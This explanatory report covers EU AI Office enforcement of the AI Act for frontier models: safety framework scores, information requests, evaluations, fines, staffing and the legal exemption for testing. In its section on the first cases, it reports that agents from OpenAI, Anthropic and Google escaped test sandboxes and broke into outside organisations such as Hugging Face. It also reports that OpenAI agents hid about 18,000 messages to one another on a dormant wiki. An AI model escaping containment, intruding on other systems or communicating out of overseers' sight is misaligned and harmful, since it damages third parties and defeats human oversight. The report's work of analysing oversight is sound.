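*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scored 12 of these frameworks on 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that matched the best framework on each criterion would have scored 54%, so companies could close much of the shortfall by adopting practices from one another's frameworks.

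These scores do not measure compliance with the Code. The researchers assessed public documents against general risk-management practice, while the AI Office receives unredacted frameworks. They also scored whether a commitment existed, not whether it was good or the company kept it. Most of the researchers worked at SaferAI, which has campaigned for early enforcement. Still, several of the weaknesses they found concern things the Code explicitly requires.

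### How an inspector could spot poor compliance

Vague thresholds are the clearest example. All 12 companies scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would tolerate, and often used words such as "severe" without a measurable condition. Many also used phrases such as "may consider" for major steps like pausing development. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also found that company frameworks typically lack explicit numerical risk thresholds. The Code requires risk tiers to be measurable, but it doesn't require a numerical estimate of risk.

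An inspector could give the framework and the test results to two experts who wrote neither. If they disagreed about whether the model had reached a tier, the tier would be too vaguely defined. The inspector could also compare the changelog with release dates. A threshold that a company loosened just before a release would deserve particular attention. Stelling and colleagues found that some companies had weakened their commitments without a clear justification.

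The company's choice of evaluator is harder to judge from the outcome, because a favourable report may simply mean that the model is safe. An inspector could learn more from the conditions of the evaluation, by asking how long the evaluators had, whether they tested the version with the fewest safeguards, and which other organisations the company approached. If the company used no external evaluator, the dates of its public call would show whether it searched early enough. The inspector can also ask for more samples of test inputs and outputs, and check them against the company's conclusions.

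Late model reports are easy to detect, because the release date is public and the AI Office knows when the report arrived. It is harder to tell whether an incident report is late, because that depends on when the company became aware of its model's involvement. Internal messages, security alerts and customer complaints could show that staff knew days before the date given in the report.

A developer's documents would also reveal weak internal oversight. The median company scored 0% for having a dedicated executive risk officer, and seven of the 12 scored 0% for involving internal audit. An inspector could ask who had the authority to stop the last release, and whether that person also ran product development.

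### Whether companies should set their own limits

The main argument for writing the Code with industry is that developers know the most about their models, and testing methods change faster than legislation. A limit fixed in law can soon become outdated, as the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold shows. The experts who led drafting of the safety chapter wanted regular updates, for example every two years, and emergency changes in rare cases.

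Critics reply that this dependence gives the largest companies too much influence. CircleID's *Researchers Warn EU AI Rules Are Deepening Reliance on Big Tech* reports the argument that they are becoming co-stewards of their own regulation. A November update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* cites a study that found they had kept earlier voluntary commitments inconsistently, with the weakest record on securing model weights. Those commitments were not legally binding, but a company that ignores the Code must still meet the Act's duties some other way.

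A more specific objection is that companies decide what counts as safe. *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’ Safety Claims* (Martino Lena, 2026) argues that providers make important judgements, such as when to stop testing, without having to disclose them as decisions. It proposes a public taxonomy that would make these choices visible without telling companies which ones to make.

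The Code already addresses part of this objection for signatories. They must justify their limits, explain how they decided to release the model, and record key decisions to show the AI Office on request. The Office can therefore examine many of the choices that concern Martino Lena, but the public usually can't. Companies that use different tests and tiers are also hard to compare, even with full access to their files.

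The Office also has to know whether the information in those files is true. Three civil society groups point out in an open letter that the most demanding duties rest on providers' own declarations (summarised in Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). They want the EU to be able to verify providers' claims, such as those about training compute and test results.

One option is for independent evaluators to work inside a company for an extended period, with employee-like access to its staff, documents and unreleased models. The AI Office will hold a workshop on such "embedded" evaluations in January 2027. The European Commission's *Call for participants* lists questions including how to settle disputes over an assessment's scope, and when a company could redact or delay the evaluators' findings.

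## How the AI Office moves from a question to a fine

When the AI Office doubts what a company has reported about its model, it can question the company informally, demand documents, test the model, require changes and ultimately fine the company. Only the Commission enforces the rules for models, so national authorities cannot run a parallel case.

| Step | Main condition | What the Commission can get |
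|---|---|---|
| Technical compliance dialogue | None | Voluntary answers and improvements |
| Request for information (Article 91) | It needs the information to assess compliance | Documents and answers |
| Evaluation (Article 92) | Documents are insufficient, or it is investigating a systemic risk | Access to the model |
| Measures (Article 93) | They are necessary and appropriate | Changes to the model or its safeguards, restriction, withdrawal or recall |
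| Fine (Article 101) | The company broke the rules intentionally or negligently | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The steps become more severe, but the Commission can skip some of them. For example, it can fine a company for failing to publish a training summary without testing the model. None of these articles requires a company to get the Office's approval before releasing a model.

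In the example from the earlier sections, a developer's model broke into a simulated company network in 40% of attempts, below the 50% tier. Suppose the developer released the model without further safeguards, and the AI Office suspects that the testers gave it too few tries at each task.

### What can start a case

The Office can act on its own initiative. Article 89 of the Act, reproduced online in Springlex's *Article 89 Monitoring actions*, allows it to monitor whether providers comply with the Act and follow the Code. The Office could therefore question a provider because of a late model report or a serious incident report.

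The Scientific Panel can raise a concern more formally by sending the AI Office an alert. Under *Article 90* of the AI Act, an alert can also be about whether a model belongs in the systemic-risk tier. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) requires a majority of the Panel's members, currently at least 31 of 60, to support an alert. The Office must then decide within two weeks whether to use its powers or close the alert without taking action. If it asks the Panel for more information, the two weeks start only when the Panel has supplied it.

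Twenty Panel members, a third of the total, can also ask the Commission to demand information from a company for one of the Panel's tasks. The Office can refuse if it considers the request unnecessary or disproportionate.

The Panel has existed only since 1 June 2026, when the Commission announced its members, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026). The European Commission reports that the Panel held a special meeting on 9 October about incidents in which models escaped control, how well people can monitor models, and AI that improves itself.

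Other people and companies have three reporting channels:

| Channel | Who can use it | What it covers | Anonymous? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Downstream complaints | Companies that build on someone else's general-purpose model | Breaches of the model provider's duties | No |
| Public complaints tool | Any person or organisation | AI systems that the AI Office supervises, such as ChatGPT | No |
| Whistleblower tool | People with a professional connection to a provider | Both models and those AI systems | Yes |

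An author who believes a developer ignored an opt-out from data mining cannot use any of these channels. The European Commission's *AI Act complaints tool* excludes complaints about model providers' duties, and the European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) is only for companies that build on the model. The author could still write to the Office, but would not have a complainant's rights. If a downstream provider's complaint leads to formal proceedings, the Commission must let that company comment before closing them.

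Downstream providers may hesitate to complain. A start-up has to give its name, and the company it complains about may be a supplier it can't easily replace. PPC Land's *EU AI Office opens three complaint routes covering Google and Meta systems* points out that the supplier can get access to the file, and that the Commission keeps personal data from the case for ten years after closing it.

Insiders are probably the most valuable source, because they may know about a test result that the company left out of its report. The European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool* lets them report anonymously and answer follow-up questions through a secure inbox. Pingen's *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool* reports that the tool launched at the end of November 2025 and that employees, contractors, shareholders and managers can all use it. For the first eight months, staff who broke a non-disclosure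 agreement to use the tool had no legal protection against retaliation. Creatives Unite's *Commission launches Whistleblower Tool for AI Act* quotes the Commission's statement that EU whistleblower law would protect them starting on 2 August 2026.

### Technical compliance dialogues

The AI Office usually begins with an informal discussion, which the European Commission calls its "first tool of choice". In the example, it would ask the company how many tries the model had and why the testers stopped there. It might suggest rerunning the test with more tries. If the company agrees, the matter could end within weeks, without a formal decision. If the company refuses, the Office can't penalise the refusal, but it can move to a step where the company has to cooperate.

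The Act also provides for a "structured dialogue", which the Office may hold before it requests information, access to a model or changes. An invitation to a structured dialogue restarts the time limit for imposing a fine, and promises a company makes in one can become binding. A technical compliance dialogue may not have these legal consequences.

### Requests for information

Under Article 91 of the AI Act, the European Commission can demand the documentation that a company must already keep, along with anything else it needs to assess compliance. It could ask the developer in the example for the logs of every attempt and for internal messages about when to stop testing. The request must state its legal basis and purpose, the deadline, and the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers.

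Under ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 75a AI Act Supervisory and enforcement powers of the AI Office*, which the AI Omnibus added, a company may decline a simple request about an AI system, but any answer it gives must be correct. If the Office makes the request by formal decision, the company must answer. For models, Article 91 requires that the provider "shall supply" the information, so there is no voluntary version. Lawyers can reply for a company, but the company remains responsible for what they send.

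A company that needs more time can ask for it before the deadline, giving its reasons. The Commission must then weigh those reasons against the harm a delay could do to the investigation.

### Testing the model

Article 92 of the AI Act lets the AI Office evaluate a model if the information it has gathered is not enough to assess compliance, or if it wants to investigate an EU-level risk from a systemic-risk model. In the second case, it doesn't have to send a request for information first. In both cases, it must consult the AI Board but doesn't need the Board's consent.

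Article 92 mentions access through a programming interface and to source code. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which sets out the procedure for evaluations and fines, specifies that the Commission can ask for the model's weights, the infrastructure that hosts it and every level of access that the company's employees have.

The type of access affects what the evaluators can find out. Through the ordinary interface, they could give the model more tries at the simulated network, but the company's filters might block these attempts. With the weights, they could also train the model to stop refusing requests and measure what a thief could do with a stolen copy. The Commission can require the company to switch off any logging that would record the evaluators' work. Otherwise, the company could see which tests they ran and prepare its next model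 for them.

The Commission may appoint independent experts to do the testing. It can choose members of the Scientific Panel directly, pick from a standing list or use a public procurement procedure. When it assesses an expert's independence, it must consider shared ownership, management and staff, as well as contracts with any provider over at least the previous 12 months. The company can object to an expert, but the objection ends the appointment only if the company "manifestly and unequivocally" proves that the expert doesn't meet the criteria.

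It is less clear how early the Office can test a model. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission can evaluate models before release. Article 92 doesn't mention unreleased models, so a company might contest such an evaluation.

### Required changes and binding commitments

Suppose the evaluators give the model more tries and it breaks into the network in 60% of attempts. The Commission can then use Article 93 of the AI Act to require better safeguards, such as stricter filters or limiting the model's hacking abilities to vetted customers. It can also restrict the model's availability, withdraw it from the market or recall it. A withdrawal would not affect copies of the weights that people had already downloaded.

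These measures have different conditions. The Commission can require a company to comply with Article 53 and with Article 54, which covers EU representatives, but this power does not extend to the additional duties for systemic-risk models in Article 55. The Commission can require a company to reduce a systemic risk only if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern". But it can restrict or withdraw a model whenever this is "necessary and appropriate", and no evaluation is explicitly required.

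The company can try to settle the matter by offering commitments during a structured dialogue. If it provides a systemic-risk model and its commitments address an EU-level risk, the Commission can make them binding and declare that there are no further grounds for action. Christoph compares this to EU competition law, where companies can end an investigation by promising to change their behaviour, without a finding that they broke the law.

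If a company breaks a binding commitment, the Commission may reopen its case. Article 101 doesn't list a broken commitment as a separate reason for a fine, though the parallel rule for AI systems (Article 75c) does. To fine the company, the Commission might therefore have to prove the underlying breach, or require a measure and wait for the company to ignore it.

In urgent cases, the Commission can order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, before it opens formal proceedings. It needs initial evidence of a breach and a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects. This power appears in the 2026 regulation on proceedings, not in Articles 91 to 93 or 101 of the Act, so a company might argue in court that the Commission had no authority to add it.

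### The maximum fine

The European Commission's *Article 101* bases the ceiling on a provider's worldwide turnover in the previous financial year:

maximum fine = the larger of (0.03 × worldwide turnover) and €15 million

| Worldwide turnover | 3% of turnover | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|
| €200 million | €6 million | €15 million |
| €500 million | €15 million | €15 million |
| €20 billion | €600 million | €600 million |

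The two limits are equal at a turnover of €500 million. Smaller companies can be fined a larger share of their turnover. For the first company, €15 million is 7.5%. For Alphabet, Google's parent company, Christoph estimates a maximum of more than €9 billion. His estimate uses the whole group's turnover, although Article 101 refers only to the provider's. He also notes that the 3% limit is lower than those in the EU's online platform law, the Digital Services Act (6%), and its data protection law (4%).

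The same ceiling applies if a company ignores a request for information, gives a misleading answer, refuses access to its model or fails to carry out a required measure. A company therefore can't reduce its maximum fine by hiding evidence of a breach. Christoph gives a lower maximum for withholding information or access, 1% of turnover or €7.5 million, but Article 101 contains no such limit. His figures appear to come from Article 99, which covers AI systems. For the company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum would be €200 million by his figures and €600 million under Article 101.

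The amount of the fine depends on the nature, gravity and duration of the breach, and must be proportionate. The Commission must also take into account any commitments the company made in a structured dialogue or under the Code.

A model provider that keeps refusing to cooperate doesn't appear to face daily penalties. Article 101 mentions "periodic penalty payments" in its rules for setting the amount, but doesn't expressly give the Commission power to impose them. Under Article 75c, by contrast, the Office can charge the makers of certain AI systems up to 5% of average daily turnover for each day they fail to comply. For a company with annual turnover of €20 billion, the maximum would be about €2.7 million a day.

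The Office's powers to inspect premises also cover only the AI systems it supervises under the European Commission's *Article 75*. It could enter OpenAI's EU offices, copy records and question staff in a case about ChatGPT, but not in a case about the underlying model alone. Article 75a allows the Office to use what it collects "only for the purpose of this Regulation". Since the AI Act also covers models, the Office might be able to use records from a ChatGPT inspection in a case about the model.

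### The company's defence and the courts

The Commission can request information, test a model and require changes without opening formal proceedings. It has to open them only when it is considering a fine. The regulation that governs these proceedings entered into force on 10 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. That was eight days after the Commission's powers began.

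Before it imposes a fine, the European Commission must send the company its preliminary findings and give it at least 21 days to respond in writing. The response can be up to 50 pages, not counting annexes that only contain evidence. In the example, the developer could argue that its original number of tries was reasonable, or that the evaluators used tools no real attacker would have.

The developer can also see the documents behind the findings, but only once it has received those findings. The Commission removes other companies' trade secrets from the developer's copies. Named outside lawyers, economists and technical experts can normally read unredacted versions, provided they don't share the contents with the developer. Neither they nor the developer can see the internal documents of the Commission, the AI Board or the Scientific Panel.

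For measures such as a withdrawal, the Act's preamble, as reproduced by Springlex, adds some general rights from the EU's 2019 regulation on product checks. These rights matter most where the AI Act has no specific procedure.

The Commission has five years from the end of a breach to impose a fine. Each investigative step, such as a request for information, restarts the five years, to a maximum of ten. Time spent in court doesn't count. Apart from these limits, the regulation sets no deadline for finishing a case.

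The company can challenge a fine before the Court of Justice of the European Union. The court can check whether the Commission followed the law, and it can also cancel, reduce or increase the fine, so a company that appeals could end up paying more.

### Staff and outside experts

The Office has few people for this work. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff shortly before the powers took effect (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). The unit is probably the same group as the 38-person AI safety team. If there are 5 to 15 providers of systemic-risk models, as the Code's drafters assumed, it has about two to seven people for each. Some of those providers release several models a year.

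The think tank Pour Demain has called for at least 160 staff to supervise general-purpose models by 2030, Christoph reports. The evaluation unit has less than a quarter of that number. Including the 34 people in regulation and compliance, which might be a fairer comparison, brings the current total to 72. If the Commission got all 38 extra posts it has proposed and gave them to these two teams, they would still have only 110 people. The Omnibus has also given the Office more AI systems to supervise.

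The Scientific Panel gives the Office expertise but not much working time. Most of its 60 members have academic jobs, and the Commission pays them only for tasks the Office requests. They are apparently not paid for alerts they prepare on their own initiative.

Outside contractors could do more of the testing, but Christoph notes that few evaluators are qualified to assess frontier models. The independence rules may reduce that number further, because experienced evaluators have often worked for the developers. Contractors also can't decide whether a company broke the law, so the Office's own staff still have to understand and defend the results.

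### Whether dialogue should come first

The Commission says it starts with dialogue because most of the relevant companies have signed the Code and are already following it. Informal discussions let the Office assess their compliance and answer their questions. The Commission expected to intensify these discussions after August 2026 and to use its formal powers when discussions were not enough. This approach also suits a small office. Many disagreements will be about testing methods that are still changing, and a company may be more open about a weakness in its tests if it doesn't expect an immediate fine.

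Critics consider the Office too cooperative as well as too small. Christoph warns that if dialogues produce only vague assurances, companies will conclude that the Office wants to avoid confrontation. The public can't see what a company promised in an informal discussion or whether it kept its word. Civil society groups have demanded that companies' declarations be verified, but this is difficult when the companies can decline to answer.

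Christoph suggests a middle course, in which the Office sends every Code signatory a formal request to show how it is meeting its commitments. Article 91 allows this, since the Commission can request information without suspecting a breach. A formal request also makes a false answer riskier, because Article 101 penalises misleading replies to such requests but doesn't clearly cover misleading remarks in an informal discussion. The burden would be modest, although the Office's staff would have to read and check all the replies. The Office has since sent its first requests, so it no longer relies on dialogue alone.

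Early enforcement of the Digital Services Act gives some idea of how long a full case might take. The largest platforms' main duties began in August 2023. Within months, as Christoph recounts, the Commission opened formal proceedings against X, and cases against TikTok, AliExpress and Meta followed. The Commission issued its first fine under that law, €120 million against X, in December 2025, about two years after it opened the case.

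Christoph argues that the early cases still changed how platforms behaved, because companies saw that the Commission was willing to act. But he notes that the platform team was larger than the AI Office's and had years of experience in competition cases. At the pace of those early cases, a case against an AI developer that began in December 2026 would lead to a fine around the end of 2028, by which time the company would probably have replaced the model several times. To deal with a dangerous model already in use, the Commission would have to rely on interim measures, required safeguards or binding commitments.

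## The first information requests and the OpenAI and Anthropic incidents

The AI Office's first cases concern events that happened before it could fine anyone for them. In July 2026, models from OpenAI and Anthropic got out of their test environments and into the computer systems of outside organisations. By 6 December the Commission had demanded information from both companies, but it had not announced formal proceedings or found that either had broken the law.

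### Two tests that reached outside organisations

Developers measure a model's hacking ability by giving it targets inside a closed test environment, or sandbox, where a successful attack harms nobody. Casovan writes in *Notes from the AI Governance Center* that OpenAI was testing two models this way in mid-July. An agent running on those models left the sandbox and broke into Hugging Face, an American company whose platform hosts AI models and datasets. *EU Engages OpenAI and Anthropic After AI Models Hacked Real Companies* identifies one model as GPT-5.6 Sol and the other as a more capable model that OpenAI had not released. The agent spent about four days inside Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI disclosed the breach in July and called it unprecedented.

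Anthropic disclosed its own case at the end of the month. Its Claude model had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*. Google disclosed on 18 September that one of its Gemini models had entered the systems of three real companies during a cybersecurity test, apparently mistaking them for part of the exercise, according to Soares (2026) in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*.

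Nobody at these companies appears to have ordered an attack on an outside organisation. The models were working on hacking tasks, and the barrier between the exercise and the internet failed. The AI Office therefore has to look at how the companies contain their tests as well as how the models behave.

### What the companies told the Commission

A Commission official said on 31 July that OpenAI and Anthropic had told the Commission about their July incidents before telling the public. The official did not rule out a more formal follow-up. The Digital SME Alliance, which represents small technology companies, complained to Soares that Europe had responded to the Hugging Face breach with silence. The Commission was evidently in private contact with the companies, but outsiders could not see what it asked them.

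Two earlier incidents at OpenAI came to light in September, and the company's reporting of those looks worse.

| Incident | When it became public | What the Commission has said about reporting |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Hugging Face | July | OpenAI told it before going public |
| Anthropic and three organisations | End of July | Anthropic told it before going public |
| OpenAI and a German-language wiki | Around the start of September | OpenAI filed an incident report, on a date the Commission won't give |
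| OpenAI and RubyGems | 11 September | OpenAI did not file a report |

In the wiki case, OpenAI's agents occupied a dormant website for two months in the spring and passed messages to one another in about 18,000 posts. OpenAI confirmed this on 5 September, although its leaders had known for weeks, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. The Act requires providers to report serious incidents without undue delay, so if that duty applied, whether OpenAI complied depends on the missing date.

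The Code may not have required OpenAI to report the wiki incident. It sets deadlines for reporting security breaches and serious harm, and The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* points out that a wiki full of agents' messages fits neither category cleanly. US law did not require disclosure either, according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI treated the episode as misalignment, meaning that the agents behaved in ways it did not intend. Euronews (2026) reported that OpenAI told the public the AI community had no clear standard for reporting such behaviour. The company promised to publish a framework, but a voluntary one would let it decide which episodes to report.

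The RubyGems incident is harder for OpenAI to explain. In May, OpenAI's models escaped from testing and interacted with RubyGems, a public library of software for the Ruby programming language. Researchers made this public. OpenAI did not submit a report, which Soares says the Act required. If Soares is right, the reporting system failed in a case that OpenAI had kept to itself, although it had worked in July, when the companies were about to publish anyway. Members of the Scientific Panel have since raised concerns that many incidents may go unreported.

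### When the first requests went out, and to whom

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information within about a month of gaining the power to do so, but sources disagree on the date. Mätzler, whose firm Prighter represents model providers in the EU and so is close to the recipients, gives 24 August in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, also places the requests at the end of August. The Next Web's *EU tech chief says AI guardrails are coming to the US anyway* gives 1 September. Most likely, the requests went out on 24 August and the Commission first spoke about them a week later.

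The number of companies contacted is less disputed. The Commission confirmed that it had written to more than 30 companies but did not name them, according to Inside IT's *EU will von OpenAI und Anthropic Klarheit über KI-Risiken* (2026). That is at least twice as many as the Code's drafters expected in the systemic-risk tier, so many of the recipients probably have only the basic duties. Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesman, described two strands, one on safety and security and one on copyright and transparency. The Commission also pressed companies that had not published a summary of their training data. Providers of systemic-risk models received additional questions about their duties under Article 55, according to Mätzler.

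The AI Office titled the document "Simple request for information". A company may decline a "simple" request only if it is asked about an AI system, and Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology, has described the requests to model providers as binding. A company that treated the request as optional because of its title would be taking a considerable risk.

Virkkunen told the Scientific Panel on 9 October that the first requests had gone to providers of the most advanced models around the world and covered three topics. In a speech in Dublin on 14 October, she listed the topics as security, external evaluation and monitoring how models are used. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the security questions included whether models run in environments they cannot break out of. Virkkunen did not name any companies in Dublin, but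 she had already told European news agencies that OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese firms had received requests. *KI-Angriffe* (2026), a German news agency report, carried this on 9 October.

Whether OpenAI and Anthropic were among the August recipients is harder to establish. Cornelißen, citing the news service Agence Europe, writes that those requests went mainly to companies not yet in informal contact with the AI Office, whereas the Commission was in close contact with both OpenAI and Anthropic. According to Bloomberg's sources, as Stanciuc relays them, the requests to the two companies came in October and were narrower, covering the breaches themselves and whether any affected organisations were based in the EU. The companies had previously supplied documents voluntarily, but the AI Office had judged the documents insufficient.

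Two rounds of requests would explain most of this: a general questionnaire in August, then specific demands to OpenAI and Anthropic in late September or early October. Virkkunen's remark that the first requests went to the most advanced providers fits less well, since it suggests the two companies were included from the start. The Commission has not published the requests or a list of recipients, so the sequence is unconfirmed.

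The AI Office could use the answers on the three topics to compare what the companies promised with what happened. The Code requires both companies to assess the risk of losing control of each systemic-risk model. If OpenAI had told the Office that GPT-5.6 Sol was very unlikely to get out of a sandbox, the breach would be evidence about the quality of that estimate that did not come from a test the company designed to measure that risk. The answers on external evaluation could show whether outsiders had examined the sandbox or only the model inside it.

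### September's warning and the response in Parliament

On 11 September, the day the RubyGems incident became public, Regnier told reporters that it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order". He added that the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall models in extreme cases. Cornelißen notes that the Commission had not previously mentioned a recall publicly in connection with specific incidents.

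A recall would do little about the kind of failure that prompted the warning, because the agents attacked Hugging Face during one of OpenAI's own tests, and withdrawing a model from European customers would not make the next test safer. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin who co-wrote the study of training summaries, made the related point to Soares that a provider can say it has shut down the model in question and now uses another. Pandit suggested checking whether companies keep their commitments under the Code, and specifying what the AI Office could require, such as cutting a model's internet access until the company has fixed the problem.

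Throughout the autumn, the Commission maintained that it needed no new law. When Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower development in September, a Commission spokesperson replied that the EU already had "everything in place" to enforce security safeguards. Virkkunen repeated on 9 October that the existing rules were adequate for rogue agents, according to The News International's *Is Europe ready for rogue AI?* (2026). Hamish Hobbs of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, called current safeguards "entirely inadequate". Virkkunen's and Hobbs's statements could both be true, since the rules may be adequate as written even if companies' safeguards are not.

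Individual members of the European Parliament have raised concerns about whether the AI Office can use its powers, though Parliament has not adopted these concerns as its position. Brando Benifei, who led Parliament's negotiations on the Act, told Soares that the Office can already get access to models, test them and restrict dangerous ones, but that the Commission must give it the political backing, money and expertise to act immediately. He also wanted clearer rules, with fines large enough to deter irresponsible conduct. Earlier in the year, when asked about the Office's technical capacity, apparently by another member, Virkkunen replied that access to models would become mandatory in August where necessary, according to Agence Europe.

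### The case that testing is exempt

The AI Office can fine companies only for conduct that the Act covers, and Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development before a company places a model or system on the market or puts it into service. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act very clearly does not apply to such work, and that it is "a bit of a stretch" to say a company has put an agent into service when the agent escapes during development. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) summarises the Euronews story.

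Other parts of the Act support him. The definition of a general-purpose AI model excludes models used only for research, development or prototyping before release. The Commission's strongest measures (restriction, withdrawal and recall) all presuppose a product on the market. Gianmarco Gori, a legal scholar at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, likewise described the Act to Soares as product legislation, built around the moments when a product reaches the market or enters service. He considers it an open question how far the Office can use its powers on unreleased models.

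A company facing a fine could also argue that it would be unfair to apply the Act to a test only once the model had escaped, because the company could not know in advance whether it was conducting exempt research or a regulated activity. Victims would still have a remedy under the exemption, because other laws cover break-ins and damage. For example, a nonprofit has sued OpenAI under California's computer crime law over the Hugging Face breach. OpenAI says the suit has no merit.

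Article 2(8) has its own exception for testing in real-world conditions. The Act uses that phrase for planned trials of an AI system outside the laboratory, and OpenAI had planned to keep its test inside the laboratory. The exception therefore does not clearly apply, even though the incident involved a real company, Hugging Face.

### The case that the Act still applies

The Commission's simplest reply is that one of the models, GPT-5.6 Sol, was no longer in development because OpenAI had released it. The exemption covers work done before a model goes on the market, so if GPT-5.6 Sol was available in the EU in July, later tests of it would not qualify. Its availability there still needs proof, because the Commission has declined to say which versions are available in the EU. OpenAI could also argue that the unreleased model did most of the damage. Whether the exemption covers Anthropic's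 test depends on whether its model was already on the EU market at the time.

For unreleased models, the Commission has to rely on the duties of systemic-risk providers. Article 55 requires them to assess and reduce risks that may stem from a model's development as well as its release and use. The definition of systemic risk is based on a model's capabilities and effects, and a highly capable model can do serious harm before anyone sells it. The Commission told Soares that these obligations apply "from the start of its large pre-training run until its retirement".

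The notification rule supports the same conclusion, since it can apply during development, months before a model's release. The guidelines also treat further training by the original developer as part of the same model's lifecycle. If OpenAI's unreleased model were a further-trained version of one already on the EU market, the Commission could argue that it was already on the market too. That argument would not apply if OpenAI had trained the model from scratch.

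Supporters of the exemption can reconcile much of this with their reading. They hold that a company must have assessed the risks of a model's development by the time it sells the model, and that a company that never sells it has no obligations. The notification rule is harder to reconcile with this reading, but notifying the Commission is a much smaller duty than containing every experiment.

The Commission's own statements are not entirely consistent. In October an unnamed official told Euronews, "We won't enforce in the testing phase", but said that the Act becomes enforceable if a model escapes and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face. Bot Mutiny adds that the incident affected customers in the EU and that the Commission compares such cases to a virus escaping from a laboratory. The official's position is narrower than the claim that duties apply from the start of training.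 It also has less support in the text, because Article 2(8) does not mention effects. The virus comparison explains why a regulator would want to act after an escape, but the most important duty is to prevent one, and that duty has to apply during testing.

Three kinds of breach seem possible:

| Possible breach | Why the exemption might not apply | What the company could reply |
|---|---|---|
| Poor risk assessment or security for a released model | The model is already on the market | The unreleased model caused the harm |
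| Poor risk assessment or security for an unreleased model | Article 55 covers risks from development | The duties begin only at release |
| A late or missing incident report | The harm happened outside the laboratory | The event was not a "serious incident" as the Act defines it |

Bloomberg's sources pointed to the second possibility, a failure of risk assessment during internal research. The first seems legally stronger, at least against OpenAI. The third requires the least technical judgement, because the Commission knows whether and when it received a report.

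The dates create another difficulty, because the duties already applied in July but the article on fines took effect only on 2 August. OpenAI could argue that the Commission can't fine it for a test that was over by then. The Commission would have a better case if it could identify a breach that continued into August, such as an uncorrected risk assessment or an unfiled report.

The Commission probably has enough to justify its requests for information, because assessing compliance includes establishing which model did what and which models were on the EU market. A fine based only on an unreleased model would be much more vulnerable to a court challenge. The Court of Justice has not ruled on the exemption.

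### Models that a company uses only internally

Besides testing models before release, developers use them for ordinary tasks such as writing code or running experiments. This is usually called internal deployment, and it raises the separate question of whether a model that does a company's daily work is still a subject of research.

The Commission's exception for purely internal use does not cover systemic-risk models. Andrš concludes that the Act may therefore apply to a company that never releases such a model, because there would be no need to exclude these models from the exception if the duties could not apply to them during internal use. However, the exception comes from the Act's preamble, which can help a court interpret the articles but cannot add duties to them.

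This argument also has a geographic limit, because for AI systems "putting into service" includes a company's own use only within the EU. A developer whose staff in Dublin use an unreleased coding agent might have put a system into service there. If only its staff in San Francisco use the agent, the connection with the EU is much weaker, even though the agent could do the same damage to a European company. Gori's remark that powers over unreleased models raise "complex interpretive questions" also applies here.

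The wiki incident might belong in this category. It went unnoticed for two months and 18,000 posts, which is a long time for a test. If the agents were doing routine work for OpenAI, the company would find it harder to rely on the research exemption than in the Hugging Face case, where it was plainly running an evaluation.

### Where the inquiries stand

Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies and could open them in December or January. A Commission spokesperson, however, said that it had only sent requests for information and was "currently assessing the replies", according to Stanciuc. Since October, news reports had described the companies as under investigation, but legally the AI Office was still gathering information.

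Opening proceedings would mean the Commission was considering a fine, but the public might learn little for a long time. On 14 October, the US Federal Trade Commission also sent both companies formal demands for documents about safety incidents, according to Axios.

A published finding would be the clearest sign that the process works, especially if it explained how the Commission interprets Article 2(8). Even a finding that the exemption protected the companies would be useful, because developers would know how the exemption applied to them and legislators would know what to change. A court could also review the finding.

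Binding commitments could come sooner. OpenAI and Anthropic might agree to separate hacking tests completely from the internet, let outside experts try to break the separation, and report any escape within a fixed number of days. That would address Pandit's concern about preventing the next incident, since the commitments would apply whichever model the company was testing. But a settlement would leave the legal question unanswered, and Google or any other developer could still argue that its tests are exempt.

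An evaluation by the AI Office would show whether it can do the technical work itself. It would have to examine the test infrastructure as well as the model, and the rules on evaluations allow it to request this. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, has been testing Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra since about 10 September, according to Cornelißen. That gives the EU some independent knowledge of frontier models. But Anthropic had offered ENISA access to its Mythos model before the new powers began, so the arrangement is weak evidence of whether the AI Office can get access when a company does not want to give it.

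The number of requests is a poor measure of progress. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute called the requests a necessary first step but not enough to enforce the Act. If the Commission closes the two inquiries without publishing its reasons, outsiders will not know whether the Commission was satisfied with the replies or doubted that the Act applied.

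## Which authority is responsible once a model is built into a product

The AI Office's first cases concern developers and their own tests. But most people use a frontier model through a product, often one made by another company. The table covers three products that use GPT-5: OpenAI's own chatbot, a recruitment tool from a German software company, and a credit-scoring tool that a German bank built for its loan officers.

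| Product built on GPT-5 | Who supervises the product | Legal basis | What it needs from the AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's chatbot | AI Office | Article 75(1) | Nothing |
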